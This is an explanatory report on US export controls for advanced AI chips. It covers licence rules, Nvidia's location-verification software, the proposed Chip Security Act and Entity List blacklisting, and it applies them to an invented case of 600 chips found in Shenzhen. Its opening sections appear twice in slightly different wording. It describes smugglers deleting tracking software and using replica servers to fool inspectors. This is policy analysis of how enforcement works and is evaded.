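# What governments and chipmakers can do after an AI chip is found in a prohibited country

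## What a location flag shows and who can be held responsible

Export controls are laws that limit which goods a company may sell abroad, to whom and for what use. The United States applies them to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly to keep them from China. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

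AI chips reach China despite export controls. US authorities believe that Chinese buyers have obtained billions of dollars' worth through third parties, with Southeast Asia as an important transit point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. (These chips are usually called GPUs, short for graphics processing units.) Diversion means moving a controlled item to a country, user or use that its export rules or licence do not allow. Officials and companies learn of diversion from location software, sales and customs records, tips and site visits. A flag is a report from any of these sources that a particular chip is probably not where it should be.

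### Which chips need a licence, and where

BIS gives each category of controlled goods a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the servers that hold them under 4A090, while codes ending in ".z" cover items from other categories that match their performance. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), controls in place before November 2026 already restricted shipments of these items to China (including Hong Kong) and Macau, and to companies headquartered there. The controls also covered reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. Similar limits apply to the rest of Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

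Some chips can go to China lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips, replacing the presumption of denial, under which a licence was refused unless there was a strong reason to grant it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip allowed under the change, though Nvidia has since stopped selling it to China. The company still took $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The first step after a flag from China is therefore to check the chip's model and any licence that covers it. An H200 in Shenzhen may be there legally, but a chip from the next generation, Blackwell, almost certainly is not.

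On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect immediately, while the public could still comment. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five countries. Exporters need no licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and they report the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and the rule also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, under a separate requirement with an exception for preapproved parties. Shipments already in transit could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US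 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

The date of a sale matters when a chip is later flagged. Before 19 November, a company could generally send advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre without a licence. Nobody had to file an application naming the site and the user, so officials have less information to compare with the flag.

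Since October 2023, a licence has been necessary if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever they physically went. BIS now maintains that this always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, or on which it remotely used more than half of the computing power, which surprised many. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the agency's earlier advice back to 2009, when it concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A seller that relied on that advice may now find that a sale it thought needed no licence was a violation.

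### The hands a chip passes through

Nvidia designs its chips, and contract manufacturers make, package and test them. A server maker installs them in servers, often eight to a machine. A distributor or reseller may then sell the servers to a data centre operator, and freight firms carry the hardware at each stage. The operator may run the chips for itself or rent out their computing power to customers in other countries. Resellers, server makers, data centre operators and freight firms are intermediaries, meaning that they handle the chip between the chipmaker and its final user.

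An indictment that the US Justice Department filed in March 2026 describes how diversion can work along this chain. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), a Brazilian news report, summarises the charges. Prosecutors allege that servers went from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, then on to China in unmarked boxes. One intermediary allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million of that equipment went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up replica servers to fool inspectors. Exame does not report any court ruling on these allegations.

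Large chip imports into Southeast Asia are weaker evidence of smuggling than they look. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but much of the demand came from Chinese companies renting computing power in data centres there, which appeared to be legal as officials then enforced the law. The November rule now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power.

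Some of the responsibility now passes to whoever receives the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre which later starts supplying that much computing power to Chinese companies needs its own BIS authorisation, even for chips it has already installed. The seller must warn the recipient of this and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. Holland & Knight adds that if the data centre refuses to supply the information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The records concern renting, but investigators could also use them when servers go missing.

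### Where a flag comes from

The newest source is Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. A data centre operator installs an open-source program on its servers that reads data such as temperature, power use and faults, without changing how the chips run, and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. For the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, Fleet Intelligence also checks cryptographically that the parts are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

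The software estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip replies to servers in known places. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and Shenzhen is some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a message between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least about 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A faster reply shows that the chip is closer than Shenzhen, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance because network congestion also delays replies. To place a chip in southern China with any confidence, the software needs a quick reply to a nearby server, such as one in Hong Kong. Exame describes the method as good enough to estimate the country in which a chip is running, but it is far too imprecise to identify a street address.

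Nvidia has made the software compulsory in stages. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power. This was a change for a company that had belonged to an industry group calling chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply. TecnoAndroid adds that the company gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would verify location.

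A more basic weakness is that the customer installs the program. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user, so the first person to see a flag may be an employee of the data centre that let the chips leave. A smuggler also has a strong reason to wipe the program before plugging the servers in again. I expect most diverted chips to stop reporting, but chips can also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled contract, a fault or a machine being in storage.

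## What a location flag shows and who can be held responsible

Export controls are laws that limit which goods a company may sell abroad, to whom and for what use. The United States applies them to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly to keep them from China. Developers link these chips together by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

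US authorities believe that Chinese buyers have obtained billions of dollars' worth of AI chips through third parties despite export controls, with Southeast Asia as an important transit point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for this type of chip.) Diversion means moving a controlled item to a country, user or use that its export rules or licence do not allow. Officials and companies learn of it from location software, sales and customs records, tips and site visits. A flag is a report from any of these sources that a particular chip is probably not where it should be.

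### Which chips need a licence, and where

BIS gives each category of controlled goods a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the servers that hold them under 4A090, while codes ending in ".z" cover items from other categories with comparable performance. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the controls already restricted shipments of these items to China (including Hong Kong) and Macau, and to companies headquartered there, before November 2026. They also covered reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. Licence requirements also apply to the rest of Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

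Some chips can go to China lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips, replacing the presumption of denial, under which a licence was refused unless there was a strong reason to grant it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip the government allows into China, though Nvidia has since stopped selling it there. The company still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. So the first things to check when a chip is flagged in China are its model and whether it has a licence. An H200 in Shenzhen may be there legally, but a chip from the next generation, Blackwell, almost certainly is not.

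On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect immediately, while it was still open for public comment. The bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five countries. Exporters that report the transactions need no licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and the bureau uses the rule to threaten governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, under a separate requirement with an exception for preapproved parties. Shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according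 to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

The date of sale therefore matters when a chip is later flagged. Before 19 November, a company could generally send advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre without a licence, so it did not have to file an application naming the site and the user. That leaves officials with less to compare with where the chips went and who used them.

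Since October 2023, an exporter has needed a licence if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever they physically went. BIS now maintains that this rule always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, or whose computing power it mostly used itself by remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the agency's earlier advice to 2009, when BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS may now regard an old, unlicensed sale as a violation even if the seller relied on that advice.

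### The hands a chip passes through

Nvidia designs its chips, and contract manufacturers make, package and test them. A server maker installs them in servers, often eight to a machine. A distributor or reseller may then sell the servers to a data centre operator, and freight firms carry the hardware at each stage. The operator may use the chips itself or rent out their computing power to customers in other countries. Resellers, server makers, data centre operators and freight firms are all intermediaries between the chipmaker and the chip's final user.

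A case that the US Justice Department brought in March 2026 illustrates how diversion can work along this chain. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), a Brazilian news report, summarises the charges, which have not been proved. Prosecutors allege that servers left the United States, passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and went on to China in unmarked boxes. They say that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of that equipment went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the participants used replica servers to fool inspectors.

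Large chip imports into Southeast Asia are weaker evidence of export violations than they appear. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, but much of the demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies. This appeared to be legal as officials then enforced the law. The November rule now requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power.

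Foreign data centres that hold the chips now share some of the responsibility. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre which later starts supplying that much computing power to Chinese companies needs its own BIS authorisation, even for chips it has already installed. The seller must warn the recipient of this and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply the information, Holland & Knight adds, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. BIS designed these duties for rented computing power, but the same records would help an investigator trace servers that have gone missing.

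### Where a flag comes from

The newest source is Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and released generally in May 2026. A data centre operator installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data such as temperature, power use and faults, without changing how the chips run, and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. For Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it also checks cryptographically that the parts are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

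The software estimates a chip's location from the time the chip takes to reply to a server. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and Shenzhen is some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal takes at least about 25 milliseconds to travel between them and back. A quick reply rules out a distant chip, but a slow one is much weaker evidence of distance because ordinary network congestion also slows replies. To place a chip in southern China with any confidence, the software needs a quick reply to a nearby server, such as one in Hong Kong. Exame describes the method as a way to estimate the country in which a chip is running. It is far too imprecise to give a street address.

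Nvidia has made the software compulsory in stages. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia and others in its industry group had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid adds that the company gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would verify location.

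A more basic weakness is that the customer installs the program. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user, so the first person to see a flag may be an employee of the data centre that let the chips leave. A smuggler also has good reason to delete the program before reconnecting the servers. Most diverted chips will probably stop reporting their location, but chips can also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as a fault, a cancelled contract or a machine being put in storage.

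Sales and customs records reveal diversion more slowly than location flags do. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving along regional trade routes in transactions between 2022 and 2025, with shell companies and research initiatives among the buyers. That is a tiny part of the billions of dollars in diversion that officials suspect. The same study linked $4.6 billion in purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US and Singaporean investigation that denies wrongdoing, but purchases alone don't show that chips were diverted. Tips from employees or competitors can identify the people involved, whose names are often missing from records.

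BIS officials also carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign sites to confirm that exported goods are there and serve their declared purpose. Nvidia has promised to do its own inspections after delivery. The alleged replica servers show how a host could deceive inspectors. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors need to come at random or at very short notice, since a host who knows the date can prepare the site.

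### What a flag leaves open

A good location flag shows that a particular chip is probably in a particular country. It may also help date the move. If a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia is flagged in Shenzhen and its software reported every day, the chip moved between the last report from Malaysia and the first from Shenzhen. If the software reported rarely, the chip could have left at any time after delivery. The flag doesn't show who moved it. The data centre may have resold the chip, a thief may have taken it, or the reseller may have sent it straight to China without delivering it to Malaysia.

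A location flag also cannot show what a reseller knew on the day of the sale, and much of export law depends on what people knew. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, for example, forbids people to sell, move or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred with it. Once people read the flag, however, they have reason to know of a violation, which may matter more to Nvidia than to the smuggler.

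A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. As TecnoAndroid points out, a company can use chips abroad without importing any components, so a server that stays in Malaysia can work for a customer in Shenzhen without raising a flag.

### The duty to report in the Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would oblige companies to pass flags on. Its fullest version of the duty is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft of July 2025. The duty falls on anyone who has received a licence "or other authorization" to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip. That person must report promptly to the head of BIS on obtaining credible information of any of the following:

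- the chip is somewhere other than the location in the licence application;
- it has gone to a user other than the one in the application;
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or spoofing the location check.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, is softer than the 2025 draft. It directs Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year, but the final rule only "may include" a reporting requirement. A report would be due if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, and evidence of tampering would count. This covers a chip that stops responding, which the 2025 draft covers only if somebody has credible information of tampering. But the amendment drops the wrong user as a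 trigger, so a chip that passes to an unapproved buyer inside Malaysia would not require a report. It leaves Commerce to clarify who must report.

Commerce may accept periodic on-site audits, attestations from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, timing checks against a trusted server, or other methods that give "significant confidence", so the mechanism need not be software. Some of these methods would flag a chip months after it had left.

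On a plain reading, the duty in the 2025 draft would mostly not cover chips exported without a licence. Its first two triggers compare the chip's location with a licence application, and a sale that needed no licence has no application, although a company might argue over the words "other authorization". On that reading, the duty would not cover most sales to Malaysian-owned data centres before 19 November 2026, but it would cover new ones, because the November rule has made a licence necessary. The 2026 text closes that gap for future shipments by covering chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad, with or without a licence. It does not clearly cover chips already in a foreign data centre, and it exempts chips inside the United States. A manufacturer that sells servers to an American front company, which then smuggles them out, has not exported them itself.

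The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, and by July a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill was set to include the measure, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed to enter the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the measure had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the text, so it was not known whether reporting would be compulsory. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

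Neither version requires the government to do anything once a report arrives. Commerce "may" verify where a chip is and keep a record of chips and their users. Neither version sets a deadline for opening an investigation or requires officials to tell Congress how they responded to a flag.

### An invented case: 600 chips in Shenzhen

Suppose a reseller sells 125 servers, each with eight Blackwell chips, to a Malaysian-owned data centre for an invented price of $300,000 per server, or $37.5 million in total. Some months later, the location software shows 75 of the servers in Shenzhen and the other 50 still in Malaysia. The 75 servers hold 600 chips and sold for $22.5 million. This case is clearer than most real ones would be, because the smugglers left the software running.

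Six parties could come under suspicion:

- **The chipmaker** designed the chips and may be the first to read the flag. It may never have dealt with the data centre.
- **The server maker** built the machines and can match serial numbers to an order.
- **The reseller** knows who placed the order and which bank account paid for it.
- **The data centre** took delivery, or signed for it. It has to explain why 75 servers are missing.
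- **The freight firm** carried the servers, perhaps under papers that somebody else filled in.
- **The final user** has the chips. The flag gives a city and no name.

If the sale took place after 19 November 2026, there should also be a licence that names the Malaysian site. A missing licence would itself be evidence against the exporter.

Governments and chipmakers have four main responses. BIS can blacklist the data centre, the reseller and others in the chain, which means suppliers need a licence to sell to them and rarely get one. It can also fine the companies that exported or sold the servers, and prosecutors can charge the people behind them. Nvidia can stop providing software updates and repairs for the 600 chips, by choice or because the law forbids it to help. The US government can ask Malaysia to investigate the firms based there.

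Supporters of these responses disagree about how far US law reaches chips already in Shenzhen and the people who hold them. They also disagree about how many cases like this one BIS's enforcement staff can handle, and whether officials will use their powers at all while Washington is negotiating with Beijing over trade.

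## The case for blacklisting buyers and intermediaries

The Entity List is the US trade blacklist. Supporters want officials to use it first when a chip is found in a prohibited country, because it can stop further deliveries while investigators are still working out what happened.

Supporters argue mainly that listing a company takes less evidence than convicting a smuggler. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant, the witnesses and the bank records may all be abroad. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* includes conduct that creates a risk of breaking the EAR among its examples. Officials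 could therefore list a data centre that cannot account for 75 servers without proving that anyone there sold them or needing a foreign court to agree. They cannot list US persons, so listing works only against the foreign part of the chain.

The list has supporters in both parties. When BIS added companies to it in October 2024, Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau under President Biden, said that companies that violate the controls "will pay a price". His successor under President Trump, Jeffrey Kessler, called the list "one of many powerful tools at our disposal", according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn wants it to be a "fast, decisive, and enforceable tool", in the words of her office's press release, *Blackburn Introduces Legislation to Limit Chinese Communist Party Influence on American Technology*.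 Her bill has a Democratic cosponsor, Mark Kelly.

### How a company gets on the list, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department can propose a company by writing to the chair. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. A majority is enough to list a company. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two more senior interdepartmental bodies and then to the President.

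The 30-day period for a vote starts only when the chair circulates the proposal. The procedure sets no deadline for circulating it, so Commerce can delay a case before that period begins. Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* describes Blackburn's bill as a way to force a vote within 30 days, but the regulation already contains that deadline. Listing a company can take much longer than 30 days. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and listed it in November 2026, the first addition in 13 months, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

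Once the committee has decided, a listing can take effect quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to give notice and invite comments. BIS publishes the listing in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and a company may learn of it at the same time as its suppliers. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), which listed 32 entities, took effect on 12 September, four days before publication.

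From that date, suppliers need a licence whenever the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. Each entry specifies the items it covers, and most of the September 2025 entries covered every item subject to the EAR, including many that normally need no licence. Almost none of the EAR's licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. Foreign suppliers must comply too, because US rules cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

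Blacklisting a buyer still adds restrictions in Malaysia, where advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026. The country rule only requires sellers to apply for a licence, but applications to supply a listed buyer face a presumption of denial, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Listing can also restrict ordinary parts that the country rule does not cover.

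Goods already on their way usually get a grace period. Under the September 2025 rule, shipments that were en route to a port on 12 September could continue under the old terms if they reached their destination by 14 October. So a company can keep receiving servers for about a month after BIS lists it.

To get off the list, a company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons. BIS estimates that preparing the request takes 15 hours. The committee votes on the same timetable, but removal has to be unanimous, so one department can keep a company on the list. The decision is final within BIS and can't be appealed under the EAR's ordinary procedure. BIS removed Sandvine, a Canadian software maker, in October 2024 after it overhauled its business and left markets where its products had been used to abuse human rights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Add 26 to Entity List for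 Breaching Export Controls*.

The low standard for listing and the high standard for removal are hard on a company that BIS lists by mistake. Alibaba says this happened to its Singapore subsidiary Apex, which BIS listed alongside Megaspeed. It denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and plans a legal challenge, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Supporters would answer that waiting for certainty lets more chips through. That argument is stronger for listing a company whose servers are missing than for listing one that only did business with such a company.

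### What listing does to chips already delivered

When BIS adds a company to the Entity List, it restricts exports, reexports and transfers to that company, but does not oblige it to return or switch off the chips it already has. Any further chips, replacement boards or software covered by US rules require a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. Eastern Eye expects Megaspeed to have more trouble maintaining and expanding its data centres.

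Blacklisting works slowly. An owner with 75 identical servers can strip one for parts to keep the others running, and smugglers who delivered 600 chips can probably deliver a few spares. It is easier to stop a company from expanding than to stop it from using the chips it has, because a company that wants thousands more chips needs a willing supplier for every purchase.

The government of the country where the servers are located can add to the pressure. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Malaysian newspaper report that Malaysia will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies in the Megaspeed listing. Servers need a building, power and cooling, so this instruction could affect installed chips much sooner than a shortage of parts would, though it would not affect servers already in Shenzhen.

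### Quicker and narrower tools

BIS can also require a licence for a particular sale by sending the supplier what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It can do this if there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer is a front or shell company for a listed one, or if the facts would justify listing the buyer itself. Officials can give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. The November 2026 rule on remote access created a similar power for chips that might end up in data centres serving Chinese companies, according to National Law Review.

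A letter is fast, but it binds only the supplier that receives it. If BIS writes to one reseller, the buyer can turn to another that doesn't know about the problem. Keeping the letters private can help investigators, who may not want a suspect to see its name in the Federal Register, but it can also leave companies unsure of the rules. That uncertainty was one of the concerns behind a licensing bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

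A temporary denial order is broader, barring a named company or person from taking part in exports under US rules and barring others from supplying them. BIS can issue one without first hearing from the target if it shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. An order normally lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. The Russian airline UTair has been under a denial order since 2022, and BIS recently renewed it for at least another 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*.

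Unlike the Entity List, a denial order can name an American company. But BIS would have to show that another violation is "imminent", meaning likely soon, and a chip flagged in Shenzhen is evidence only of a past violation. An unfilled order from the same buyer, through the same reseller, would help BIS make that case.

The Unverified List is the mildest of these tools. It names foreign companies whose end-use checks BIS could not complete for reasons outside the US government's control. Suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions to sell to them, and must get a signed statement from the buyer before a sale that needs no licence. BIS does not presume that it will refuse licences for sales to these companies.

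The Unverified List is mainly useful as a threat. Under a policy announced in 2022, BIS can move a company from it to the Entity List if the agency still cannot complete its check within 60 days. The move can take far longer. BIS put Small Leopard Electronics, a Chinese company, on the Unverified List in 2023 and moved it to the Entity List only in October 2024, after what the agency called "dilatory and evasive conduct" during a check.

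### Replacement companies

The main objection is that each listing names a company, and a new company is cheap to set up. Senator Pete Ricketts, who pressed Commerce to list Megaspeed, made a similar point in April 2026 about controls on chipmaking equipment, calling them "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). He was promoting a bill that would tighten those controls.

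After the United States restricted the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, its leaders formed Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and business relationships, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The Biden administration listed another server maker, Inspur, in 2023. Intel and IBM resumed business with its subsidiaries soon afterwards, and one subsidiary moved its registered address to a site about two kilometres from the parent. The table adds two cases from BIS's listing rules in which other companies bought goods for a listed company.

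| Listed party | Year listed | Who replaced it or bought for it | When BIS listed them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Engineering Research Organization (Pakistan) | 2014 | Nine front companies and purchasing agents | October 2024 | About 10 years |
| Sugon (China) | 2019 | Nettrix | March 2025 | Nearly 6 years |
| Two units of the chipmaker SMIC (China) | 2020 | Two companies that acquired chipmaking equipment for them | September 2025 | Nearly 5 years |
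| Inspur (China) | 2023 | Six subsidiaries | March 2025 | About 2 years |

The gaps show how long BIS took to catch up, not how quickly the replacements appeared, and some of the Pakistani front companies may have been only a year or two old. The table also leaves out every replacement that BIS never found, so it cannot give a replacement rate. Still, these cases suggest that a listing does not end the problem, because in each one a listed party could get US goods through somebody else, possibly for years.

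A blacklisted reseller or freight firm is easier to replace than a data centre, because it may need little more than an office, a bank account and a director. An eight-chip Blackwell server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so a data centre with 1,000 chips needs up to about 1.75 megawatts before cooling, in a building that an inspector can visit. A replacement company with no trading history should also worry an honest supplier, and BIS tells exporters to treat that as a warning sign. BIS can make replacement harder by listing an address without a company name, if several listed companies share the address or BIS does not know who is there. Suppliers then need a licence for any company using that address.

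### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them. The Treasury has long used the same ownership test for financial sanctions. Previously, a BIS listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. BIS said this encouraged listed companies to create new companies and forced the agency to keep publishing rules to cover them.

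Suppliers have to add up the stakes that listed companies hold in a company. If a data centre and a reseller, both listed by BIS, set up a new company and own 30 percent and 20 percent of it, the total is 50 percent and the restrictions apply to the new company. If the reseller owns only 19 percent, the restrictions do not apply, although a large minority stake is a red flag that calls for further checks.

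The same test then applies to any company that the new company partly owns. If the new company owns half of a second company, the restrictions cover the second company too, even though the two listed companies' combined economic share in it is only 25 percent (half of 50 percent). If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

Suppliers are liable for getting this wrong, even by honest mistake. A supplier that knows of a listed owner but cannot work out the size of its stake must find out or obtain a licence before it ships. That could mean a lot of research into private companies in places with poor ownership records. The direct burden on BIS looks small by comparison. In the Federal Register (2025) notice that first suspended the rule, the agency estimated that a year without it would mean 245 fewer licence applications.

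The rule would cover the simplest evasion, a subsidiary that a listed company openly owns. It is much weaker against hidden owners, because it is based on shareholding rather than influence. Sugon's leaders could have founded Nettrix without triggering the test if Sugon and other listed companies held less than half of it. An owner can also put the shares in the name of a cousin or an employee. BIS can still list such a company individually, but it would again have to find replacement companies one at a time.

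The Affiliates Rule took effect at the end of September 2025, but BIS suspended it on 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Until then, a separate company wholly owned by a listed one is not subject to the restrictions unless BIS lists it by name. BIS can still send letters to that company's suppliers, because its power to act against fronts and shell companies does not depend on the Affiliates Rule.

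### Listing the companies in the Shenzhen case

In the invented case, 75 of the 125 servers that a reseller sold to a Malaysian data centre turn up in Shenzhen. Suppose the data centre has another 40 on order. If BIS begins with a listing, any of those 40 already in transit when it takes effect might still arrive under the grace period. BIS would do better to first tell the reseller and the server maker in writing, before the servers ship, that the order needs a licence.

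BIS would then ask to inspect the data centre. If an inspector counted 50 servers there, that would confirm the most important part of the flag. If the operator refuses, stalls or gives false information, that conduct is itself a ground for listing. If Malaysia's government delays the visit, BIS could put the data centre on the Unverified List and start the 60-day period.

The data centre is the obvious candidate for the Entity List because it signed for 125 servers but has only 50. Thieves may have taken the rest, in which case listing the company would punish a victim, but a company that loses $22.5 million worth of controlled equipment may still pose a significant risk. The data centre could later ask to be removed from the list by showing who took the servers and what it has changed.

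The case against the reseller is weak if it has records proving that all 125 servers reached Malaysia and that it checked the buyer. If the reseller is American, BIS cannot list it and would have to consider a denial order or a penalty instead. The case against the freight firm is even weaker if somebody else filled in the papers.

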